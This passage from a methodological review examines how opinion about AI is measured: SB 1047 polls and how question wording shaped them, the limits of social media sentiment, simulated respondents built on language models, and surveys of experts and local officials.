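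On regulation, 86% told Quinnipiac that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found 66% support for more regulation in October (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people the same month, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). These results suggest that a clear majority wanted more regulation, but the pollsters asked about different things, so the range from 66% to 86% doesn't show how large that majority was.

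These results also fit the mildly positive average in the daily series, because a person can support further development of AI and still think it is going too fast.

### One bill, five questions

Polls on a single bill show how much question wording matters. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Groups for and against the bill had commissioned polls, in which support ranged from 28% to 78%.

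David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) told voters that a bill would require companies to test their AI systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the systems could "cause catastrophic harm to society". The question mentioned no objections to the bill. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the poll.

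The California Chamber of Commerce described the bill very differently in its own poll, which it promoted just before the final votes. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the question in full. Respondents read that "small startup companies" might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", but nothing about safety tests or catastrophes. In the preceding question, they had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California. As The American Prospect pointed out, the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups could afford.

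The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gave the supporters' case first and the opponents' case last. AIPI's director and Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill, agreed on the wording of a later poll and put the supporters' case last. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results.

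| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Case in the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | For | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Both, opponents last | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered US voters | For | 78% | 12% | 10% |
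| AIPI and Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both, supporters last | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The May poll of Californians and the national September poll described the bill in almost identical words, and their results differ by one point even though they were four months apart and used different recruitment methods. Support was 65% in AIPI's *Poll* of Californians on 4 and 5 August, but 28% in the Chamber's poll of the state, which began on 9 August. Opinion in California can't have changed that much in a few days, so the wording of the question mattered far more here than who answered it.

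The jointly written question is the fairest of the five, and its result is close to AIPI's July figure even though the order of the arguments was reversed. But within that poll, support dropped from 62% on the first question to 54% when people chose between more detailed versions of the two sides' arguments, and to 48% when they also learned which politicians and public figures were on each side. The 62% figure measures what Californians thought after reading a short, balanced summary, and most voters never read one.

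### Answers without settled opinions

Many respondents had probably formed no view of SB 1047 before the interview. In AIPI's July survey, 59% supported the bill and 22% were unsure just after reading a description of it. When AIPI later asked the same people whether their state legislators should vote for it, 47% supported it and 38% were unsure. Yet almost all of them answered when asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. That question had no "not sure" option, and 60% chose "just right".

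Removing the "not sure" option can also create opposition. In the YouGov poll, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. When a second question asked only whether the governor should sign or reject the bill, 80% chose sign and 20% chose reject. Support rose by only two points, but opposition grew by two-thirds. Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill and paid for the poll, used the 80% figure in the headline of *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

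Attitudes to AI also seem only loosely connected to people's other views. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It sorted respondents into 11 groups by their broader values, and the share favourable to AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. This could mean that many people answered without much thought, or that they had thought about AI and found good reasons on both sides. Interviewing the same people again would help show which, since improvised answers should change more often.

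Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with statements, and in 2025, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% agreed that such products make them nervous. At least 11% must have agreed with both. Mixed feelings are a plausible explanation, since research reviewed by Flanders and Nungsari finds that positive and negative attitudes to AI often coexist. But the same pattern would appear if some people agreed with everything. Asking half the sample about the opposite statement would show how much of the agreement comes from the format.

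The daily survey has the same weakness. In an earlier weekly survey, Jones asked how much people opposed or supported AI development, and the average in April 2022 was equivalent to +0.48 on the current scale. The new series, which asks people how much they agree with a statement, began two years later at +0.99. Support may have grown, but the new format could account for some of the difference. A constant agreement bias would raise every reading in the new series by the same amount, so it wouldn't explain the decline since 2025.

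Even a firm opinion may matter little to the person who holds it. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The rise is too large to be sampling error in a poll of ordinary size, and it put AI level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. In California in 2024, 47% of AIPI's respondents said a state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, and people asked about one bill in isolation may exaggerate its effect on their vote.

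### Who pays for the poll

Besides influencing how questions are worded, sponsors choose which subjects to poll on and which results to publish. The Chamber of Commerce gave its SB 1047 result to a political newsletter before it published the question. AIPI says on its website that the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and those two aims can conflict. More recently, Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) announced that voters in one Republican congressman's district opposed his "efforts to weaken AI laws", a description that he would probably reject.

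A question's wording can also favour the poll's sponsor without obviously disparaging the other side. The *AI Index Report* includes a poll by Ipsos and Google in which people chose between "advancing science, medicine, and other fields" and "protecting industries through regulation". The result might have been different if the choice had been between advancing AI and protecting people from its risks.

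A poll can be accurate even when its sponsor has a stake in the result. The supporters' two polls on SB 1047 were one-sided but described real provisions of the bill. The best safeguards are to publish every question in the order people saw it and, where possible, to agree on the wording with an opponent, as AIPI and Ball did. Neither safeguard helps if a sponsor keeps an unfavourable poll private.

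### Language models as respondents

Survey data can include answers that language models wrote without the researcher's consent, when a paid respondent uses a chatbot or a fraudster runs many automated accounts. Standard checks no longer catch these answers reliably. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks it faced. Opt-in panels are more exposed to fraud than probability panels, because a fraudster can create accounts on an open site but can't easily get a random invitation by post. Probability panels can still include invited respondents who paste the questions into a chatbot.

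A small share of machine answers can distort a trend. If support among people stays at 50%, but machines go from zero to 10% of respondents and 90% of them express support, measured support rises to 54%. That increase would be almost statistically significant between two samples of 1,000. Machines are less likely to have caused the decline in the daily series. Even if every machine strongly disagreed with AI development, they would have to make up about 13% of recent respondents to pull the average from 0.99 to 0.46. Machines that favoured AI would have made the decline look smaller.

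Some researchers use simulated respondents on purpose. They give a model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, and ask it to answer as that person would, repeating this for thousands of descriptions. The method appeals to them because it costs very little and avoids the problem of people refusing to take part. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the characteristics of real participants in American surveys. The model's answers reproduced many of the patterns in the participants' answers.

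Later tests were less encouraging. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's average ratings of social and political groups were close to those in a major American survey. But its answers varied too little between simulated people, changed with small edits to the prompt, and differed when the researchers reran the same prompt a few months later. Current models are far more capable and may do better on all three counts.

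The main problem with using a model to track opinion on AI is that it has no access to opinions people have not yet expressed, and greater capability doesn't solve this. A model with training data that ended in early 2025 could have learned that support was rising, but not that it was about to fall. It would also have had little reason to expect that Americans under 30 would become more worried than those aged 50 to 64. Giving the model recent polls would help, but then the information comes from the polls.

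Descriptions of people also poorly predict their views on AI. In the daily survey, a model based on age and date explained under 2% of the variation in support. Researchers could treat simulated answers like machine labels and correct them with a real sample, using the methods Angelopoulos and colleagues developed. How much this reduces the number of real respondents needed depends on how well the simulation predicts individual answers. With a correlation of 0.3 between simulated and real answers, the reduction would be only about 9%, even with an unlimited number of simulated respondents.

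The models may also be biased on this subject, since they would be answering questions about their own kind of technology. Trabelsi and colleagues found inflated AI salary estimates, which is a good reason to check for such bias. Simulated respondents are more useful for testing a questionnaire. A researcher can test several versions of a question on a model, look for ambiguous or loaded phrases, and then give the best two versions to randomly chosen halves of a real sample.

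## Whether news and social media stand for the public

In 2023, surveys and measures based on people's posts seemed to contradict each other on attitudes toward AI. Posts are an appealing substitute for a survey because people write about AI every day without a pollster asking them to.

### Popular models and a worried public

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* includes scores from Quid, a company that sells social media analysis. Quid labelled 6.69 million posts from 2023 and gave 16 AI models quarterly net sentiment scores on a scale from -100 to +100. Every score was positive. In the last quarter, they ranged from 36 for Google's Gemini to 94 for GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model.

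The same chapter reports a sharp rise in worry about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023. Counting "more excited" as positive and "more concerned" as negative puts Pew's results on Quid's scale.

| Measure | What people were judging | Earlier score | Later score |
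|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US adults | More AI in daily life | -43 (December 2022) | -68 (summer 2023) |
| Quid, social media posts | GPT-4 | +42 (first quarter of 2023) | +44 (fourth quarter) |
| Quid, social media posts | Stable Diffusion, an image generator | +40 (first quarter) | +45 (fourth quarter) |
| Quid, social media posts | Copilot, an AI assistant | +56 (first quarter) | +67 (fourth quarter) |

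Both sets of results can be right. Quid measured sentiment about particular AI models among people who write about them, whereas Pew asked a sample of all adults about AI in daily life. A programmer who praises GPT-4 for fixing her code may also fear the use of AI in hiring. Someone who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to review GPT-4 online but can still tell Pew he is worried about AI. In a University of Toronto survey that autumn, only 55% of Americans said they had heard of ChatGPT.

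Part of the gap probably arises because people who choose to post about a model are keener on AI than other well-informed people. The difference between products and daily life probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Ipsos asked Americans about AI products and services in 2023, only 37% agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 63% said such products made them nervous. Lack of awareness doesn't explain the gap either, since Pew found that among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 47% were more concerned than excited and 15% were more excited than concerned, a score of -52.

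Some of the posts were also advertisements. One sample post about Stable Diffusion offers compressed versions of the model and invites readers to contact the company that makes them, and another promotes a video. A classifier would probably label both as positive. Stanford HAI describes Quid's method only as AI-powered language processing and gives no kappa or F1, so readers can't tell how often the labels were right.

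The highest scores went to models that few people discussed. GraphCast's share of the conversation rounded to 0%, while GPT-4 had 45% in the last quarter. That quarter's 16 scores average 68, or about 50 when weighted by share of conversation. Stanford HAI describes these as shares of all AI conversation, but they add up to between 94% and 100% in every quarter, so they seem to leave out posts that discuss AI without naming one of the models. Many worries about jobs or schools would appear in those posts.

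Quid's scores also mix complaints about a product with arguments over policy. Stanford HAI lists two main sources of negative sentiment about GPT-4: crashes of the ChatGPT website, and the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Users complain about crashes because they want to use the product, whereas supporters of the letter want to pause development. The report also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose post calling the proposed pause "a terrible idea" is negative in tone but favourable to AI.

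Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) also had a section on social media, based on 2.74 million posts according to Quid's *The 2023 AI Index Report Reveals Key Industry Trends* (2023). The public opinion chapters in the 2025 edition (Capstick, 2025) and the 2026 edition (Stanford HAI, 2026) use surveys instead.

News coverage matched Pew's trend better than Quid's scores did. Ryazanov and colleagues read news sentences containing danger language and found that AI was the source of the danger about twice as often after ChatGPT's launch as before. But this is weak evidence because it compares only two periods of news with two waves of a survey.

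### Who posts, and how often

Social media users differ from the general public, and those who post about AI differ from it even more. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 137,154 posts in a Reddit forum, notes that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. It calls the forum's members a "highly-imperfect proxy" even for ChatGPT's users.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues used a language model to infer the occupations of people who tweeted about ChatGPT, which it could do for 31% of users. Computer programmers contributed the most tweets (14.3%), well above their share of any country's workforce, followed by general and operations managers (11.2%) and graphic designers (8.7%). The United States accounted for 26.3% of tweets and India for 7.8%, so the overall result doesn't represent any one country. The researchers argue that Twitter's skew is an advantage because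 they wanted to study how people with a stake in the technology argue about it. That is a good reason to use Twitter for their study, but not for measuring what the public thinks.

Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, but analysts of social media usually have to guess who the users are. Rauchfleisch and colleagues checked the countries their model had inferred for a sample of 500 users. The inferred country matched the user's location field 96.4% of the time, but when the researchers read the whole profile, it seemed right only about 83% of the time. Even perfect demographic data wouldn't reveal the opinions of people who never post, and these people may differ from posters of the same age and occupation.

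A few users also write most of the posts. Pew found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults. If 90 people who like a chatbot post about it once each and 10 people who hate it post 15 times each, 62.5% of the posts are negative even though 90% of the people are positive. The average in this example is only 2.4 posts per person, the same as in the ChatGPT corpus, so a low average doesn't rule out this problem. Averaging each user's posts before averaging across users gives each user equal weight. Rauchfleisch and colleagues did this as a check, and their main findings held.

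### Ranking, bots and AI-written posts

Most platforms rank posts partly by how likely people are to react to them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ranking by engagement showed Twitter users more angry and hostile political tweets than a chronological feed did. An analyst who collects only popular posts, or weights posts by likes, carries this bias into the results. Collecting every matching post reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because people reply to the posts that the platform shows them.

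Weighting by popularity also favours prominent people, whose views of AI can differ from the public's. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared the views of 100 AI influencers with those of the American public. The influencers saw many potential benefits in AI, whereas the public saw only a few and worried about losing control of it. Among the influencers, academics, younger people and non-billionaires held views closer to the public's.

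Bots are accounts that post automatically. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated that bots made up 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts. Their share of posts can be much larger. If 10% of accounts are bots and each posts five times as often as a person, bots write 36% of the posts. Removing bots is difficult because detection tools make many mistakes. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) showed that a widely used tool often misclassified people as bots. An analyst who relies on such a tool may delete the posts of people who tweet a lot about AI.

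Language models have made automated posts harder to recognise. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum between late 2024 and early 2025, and members learned about it only when the moderators told them. A post written with AI can still express a real opinion, for example when someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. The bigger risk for opinion research is one person or company producing thousands of posts that seem to come from different people. This is a particular concern when measuring attitudes toward AI, because AI companies and their critics both have reasons to make their side look larger.

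### What a keyword search collects

Keyword searches often return more irrelevant texts than relevant ones. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched five kinds of media for texts that contained both a health term and a term for language models. They found 62,783, but a language model classified only 21,773 (35%) as being about using such models for health. One irrelevant match was about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays. The relevant share ranged from 31% on Reddit to 73% in press releases about research, so differences between media in the unfiltered results would partly have reflected how much irrelevant material each contained.

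Searches can also miss relevant posts, such as those that name a product but never mention "AI". Some search terms select for an opinion as well as a subject. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) collected Reddit posts and comments containing "AI slop", which is a sensible way to study what people mean by the insult. That collection could not be used to estimate how many people dislike AI-generated content, because people who like it rarely call it slop.

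Moderators and users change the corpus too. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* started with 849,603 posts from 20 Reddit forums and excluded about 181,000, or 21%, because someone had deleted or removed them. If moderators remove insults more often than praise, the remaining posts will look friendlier than the original discussion.

### Who can get the data

Researchers have lost much of their access to social media since ChatGPT's launch. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets through a free programme for academics, and their corpus ends on 1 February 2023. That same week, Twitter announced that it would end free access. It later charged $5,000 a month for a million tweets, so collecting the same number would have cost $20,000. Reddit began charging heavy users in July 2023. It also cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers had relied on, and later restored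 access only for moderators.

Access now influences which platforms researchers study. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* cites the accessibility of Reddit's data as one reason for choosing it, and other researchers use archived copies of Reddit. If early results come from one platform and later ones from another, differences between the platforms can look like a change over time. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found more positive than negative posts on Twitter, whereas *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* found 38% negative and 20% positive posts on Reddit between 2022 and 2025.

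Researchers can also lose access to data partway through a study. Starting on 18 August 2024, Zhou and colleagues could not access new TikTok videos because of an error in the company's research service, and TikTok had not fixed it when they revised their paper. They also warn that Pushshift's Reddit data may be incomplete.

European law has restored some access. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to let qualifying researchers use publicly visible data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request data that the public can't see, which could include how a platform ranked posts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

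These rights cover only research that helps people understand "systemic risks" in the European Union, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A study of coordinated campaigns about AI could qualify, but a general tracker of American attitudes to AI probably couldn't. The Commission's first list of very large platforms, in April 2023, included Twitter, TikTok and YouTube but not Reddit.

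### The record against polls

Researchers have been trying to replace polls with social media since about 2010. *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan et al., 2010) found correlations as high as 0.8 between the sentiment of tweets and survey results, including consumer confidence. *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch et al., 2021) reexamined the link between consumer confidence and tweets containing the word "jobs". Other researchers had found that this link disappeared after 2011, and using better classifiers and removing tweets that weren't about employment did not restore it. The result depended heavily on small choices, such as how many days to average over, and the paper found no evidence that the original correlation was more than chance.

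Election forecasts followed a similar course. *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) reported that parties' shares of tweets came close to their shares of the vote in Germany's 2009 election, but it counted only parties already in parliament. *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen, 2012) added the Pirate Party, which was popular with internet users. The same method then put that party first, although it had won only 2% of the vote.

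Social media can work better as a supplement to polls. Beauchamp (2017), in *Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data*, trained a model on state polls from the 2012 US presidential campaign and used tweets to estimate opinion where and when polls were missing. This method needs a steady supply of polls, and the relationship between tweets and polls may not last beyond the campaign.

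For AI, the comparison between social media and surveys still covers too short a period to settle much, and the result depends heavily on which company the analyst chooses. On Reddit, negativity about OpenAI grew between late 2022 and late 2025, while negativity about Anthropic fell. Neither trend matches Pew's measure of concern, which rose sharply in 2023 and then barely moved until 2025. In a stricter test, analysts would choose the search terms and classifier in advance and compare the results with a frequent survey, such as Jones's daily series, over several years.

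### Different channels, different pictures

If news and social media both reflected public opinion, they should at least resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues compared news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit from December 2022 to December 2024. TikTok and YouTube were the most positive about health uses of language models. News was the most negative, though its average tone was roughly neutral, and Reddit had the widest range. Overall, tone became more positive, even though concern about AI among Americans had risen. These results come from a word-counting program and measure tone rather than stance.

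The risks mentioned also differed by channel. Concerns about the quality of information, such as false answers, appeared in 78.9% of news articles and 76.1% of YouTube videos. Risks to human care and support appeared in 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts. Length may explain some of the gap between channels, since the average YouTube transcript had 5,452 words and the average TikTok transcript had 276.

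The channels also covered different subjects. Therapy and other mental health support came up in 30.7% of Reddit posts and 26.5% of TikTok videos, while news and press releases gave more attention to clinical decisions. Someone who followed only the news would have underestimated how much people were discussing chatbots as therapists. The study can't show which channel is closest to public opinion, because it includes no survey.

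*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* combines a ten-question scale of trust, tested on 934 people, with 68 interviews and a large corpus of posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The scale covers three aspects of trust: whether AI is capable, whether it seems caring and socially competent, and whether it explains itself and gives sources.

Capability mattered in both the survey and the Weibo posts, but other subjects were prominent in only one of them. Privacy, copyright and misinformation were common concerns on Weibo, but the survey's trust scale leaves them out because the researchers treat them as conditions surrounding trust rather than parts of it. Warmth and care formed a distinct part of trust in the survey but were a smaller subject on Weibo. Ranking concerns by the number of posts would have missed much of what made people trust AI.

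The study doesn't test whether posts can track survey results over time. Its posts date from January 2023 to September 2024, and its main survey took place in December 2025, with different people. The respondents were also young (29 on average), well educated and recruited from an online panel. The questions about explanations have a further weakness, because someone who distrusts AI completely could still agree that they would trust it more if it explained itself.

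The Weibo data show how an event can be mistaken for a change of opinion. Posts about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, surged in the last days of August 2024. Because 83% of posts about misinformation and deepfakes were negative, the surge would have lowered a simple sentiment index. After the researchers adjusted for subject and search term, the share of negative posts rose by only 0.32 points over the whole period (95% confidence interval -1.82 to 2.47).

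### What text does better

Text is most useful when something has just happened. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* compared Reddit posts before and after new models came out. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points. Some users complained that their writing and coding had suffered, and others that they had lost a companion. An annual survey would have missed the first reaction and might not have included a question about grief over a chatbot.

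Posts can also show why a score moved. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the number of Reddit posts that mentioned only its models rose from 119 to 2,253, and the negative share rose by 16 points. Much of the anger came from people who couldn't use the model because of errors and downtime. Others praised its abilities and low price, or objected to its refusals on politically sensitive subjects. A pollster could turn each of these reactions into a survey question to find out how many people outside Reddit share it.

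## Measuring the views of experts, officials and company leaders

Polls of adults and collections of social media posts include few of the people who build AI, make laws about it or run the companies that sell it. Researchers study this elite by surveying its members or by analysing what they say in parliaments, hearings, official filings and online forums. Researchers who use surveys have trouble defining the group and getting its members to respond. Texts are easier to collect, but politicians and executives choose their words for an audience.

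### Who counts as an expert

Nobody keeps a complete list of AI experts from which a pollster could draw a random sample. Pew Research Center compiled its own list for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using authors and presenters at 21 conferences that ranged from NeurIPS, a leading academic meeting on machine learning, to trade events such as the AI Summit New York. Pew identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, found email addresses for 7,933 and got answers from 1,013 of those, or about 13%.

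Under this definition, someone who speaks at a trade event about AI in finance counts as an expert, but an engineer at a leading AI company who never publishes or presents does not. A different list of conferences could have given different results, because experts disagree. In the survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of respondents were men. If half had been women, and men and women had each answered the same way, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

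Pollsters usually correct such imbalances by weighting, but that requires knowing the group's true make-up. Pew Research Center had no such benchmark, so it left the answers unweighted and cautions that they represent only the people who responded. The survey's margin of error of 3.1 points covers chance variation but not any bias from the choice of conferences or from most experts not replying.

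A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 56% of the 13% who answered are optimistic, but only 40% of the others are. The true share is then 42%, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the answers alone.

Efforts to raise the response rate can also change who replies. Pew's first 600 invitations produced very few completed surveys, so the centre waited for the academic year to begin, offered a $25 gift card and rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic's importance. That wording may have attracted people with strong views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports a 2024 survey on whether AI could have experiences of its own, avoided this problem by telling researchers only that the questions concerned AI. Just 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, but these 582 respondents had not volunteered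 because of an interest in machine consciousness.

Response rates can differ sharply between groups of experts. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would match human abilities. About 65% of the people they contacted from conferences on human-level AI replied, compared with 10% of those from a Greek association of AI researchers. Pooling the answers therefore gave extra weight to people who had chosen to work on human-level AI.

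Smaller surveys often rely on the researchers' own contacts. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, received only 53 responses despite extensive outreach. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited from one conference and from professional networks, and its sample underrepresented industry researchers relative to their influence. Such surveys can reveal arguments and priorities that others have missed, but their percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole profession.

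### Where experts and the public disagree

Pew asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions in August 2024. The table shows some of the results, several of which Stanford HAI also reproduces. Every row except the last is about the next 20 years.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
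| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% |
| The government will regulate AI too little, rather than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The 50-point gap in the first row is about how people do their jobs, not whether they will have jobs. Someone can expect AI to make radiologists' work better and still think hospitals will employ fewer radiologists. Stanford HAI describes the gap as one "on jobs", which makes the two questions easy to confuse. The gap on whether there will be fewer jobs is 25 points. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public.

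The two groups nearly agree on regulation, so the experts' optimism doesn't mean they want governments to leave AI unregulated. Most people in each group also had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

Experts may be more optimistic because they know more about AI or because they have more to gain from it. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The gap in trust between company and university researchers also suggests that where researchers work affects their views, although people who trust AI companies may be more willing to work for them. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

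### Forecasts and extreme risks

Forecasts have an advantage over general opinions because researchers can eventually check them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts every month. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

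Experts on the panel generally expect AI to spread faster than the public does. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 10%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the expert figure as 80%, but its text and chart data support 18%.) On questions about what AI will be able to do, the public's forecasts matched the experts' only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The public's greater pessimism in Pew's survey therefore probably doesn't come from expecting more capable AI. However, LEAP's public sample isn't typical. It consists largely of unusually engaged participants in earlier research, though the institute weights the sample to match the population.

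Even careful forecasters can misread a complicated question. One early LEAP question involved predicting how other people would judge AI progress, and readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers. The institute then revised its report, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting that a quarter of one's colleagues will call progress "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

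LEAP first repeated a question from its initial survey in 2026, so it has only recently begun to measure how individual forecasts change over a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes this repeat, which asked about AI's effect on society by 2040.

Surveys on extreme risks ask about events that may be decades away, so nobody can check most of the answers soon. The largest survey of AI researchers on the subject, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%, or at 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. A catastrophe with a specified cause can't be more likely than one with any cause, so the difference shows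 how much the answers depend on what a question brings to mind.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a much smaller survey, in which 10% of the 1,090 people invited responded. Most of its AI safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme, so any difference it finds between safety researchers and others could reflect the views of that programme's participants rather than those of safety researchers in general.

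LEAP's survey on major AI risks ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters considered a major AI-driven harm event, which includes disasters far short of extinction, more likely than not by 2050. The institute also asked for many of the forecasts under specified scenarios of AI progress. This is helpful because two people who agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be can still give different overall risks if they disagree about how likely it is.

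Past accuracy offers little help in deciding whether to believe specialists or superforecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. But in the same tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

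### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The population is easier to define in surveys of officials, because official lists record who holds office. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, asking the same questions before and after ChatGPT's launch.

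| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in overall support for regulation is about three times what chance could easily produce between two random samples of this size. It is also consistent with the rise in public concern that Pew recorded between December 2022 and summer 2023. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but two surveys aren't enough to separate its effect from that of other events that year.

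Across the two years, 80% of officials supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but only 24% supported a universal basic income. These preferences may change as officials learn more, since 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. In addition, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years.

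Hatz and colleagues did not survey members of Congress or state legislators, so the results don't extend to them. Local officials may influence state law, but a county commissioner faces less pressure from AI companies than a senator does.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Politicians often state their positions on the record, so researchers can compare parties without persuading anyone to complete a survey. To study how parties talk about AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used mainly lower-house debates and left out procedural remarks. The countries include the United States, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and much of Europe, but the results don't represent parliaments everywhere because they chose countries whose official records they could divide into individual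 speeches.

Speeches about AI and work are rare, so the researchers searched in two stages. They first used multilingual word lists to find speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies, keeping the lists broad to miss as few relevant speeches as possible. This produced 19,411 candidates. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to classify each candidate in its original language by whether it connected AI to work. This left 5,317 speeches.

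The model also labelled whether each relevant speech presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both. It assigned up to two proposed responses from four categories:

- **Enablement and investment**, such as infrastructure and support for firms that adopt AI
- **Regulation and restriction**, such as worker safeguards, bans and robot taxes
- **Training**, such as teaching workers new skills
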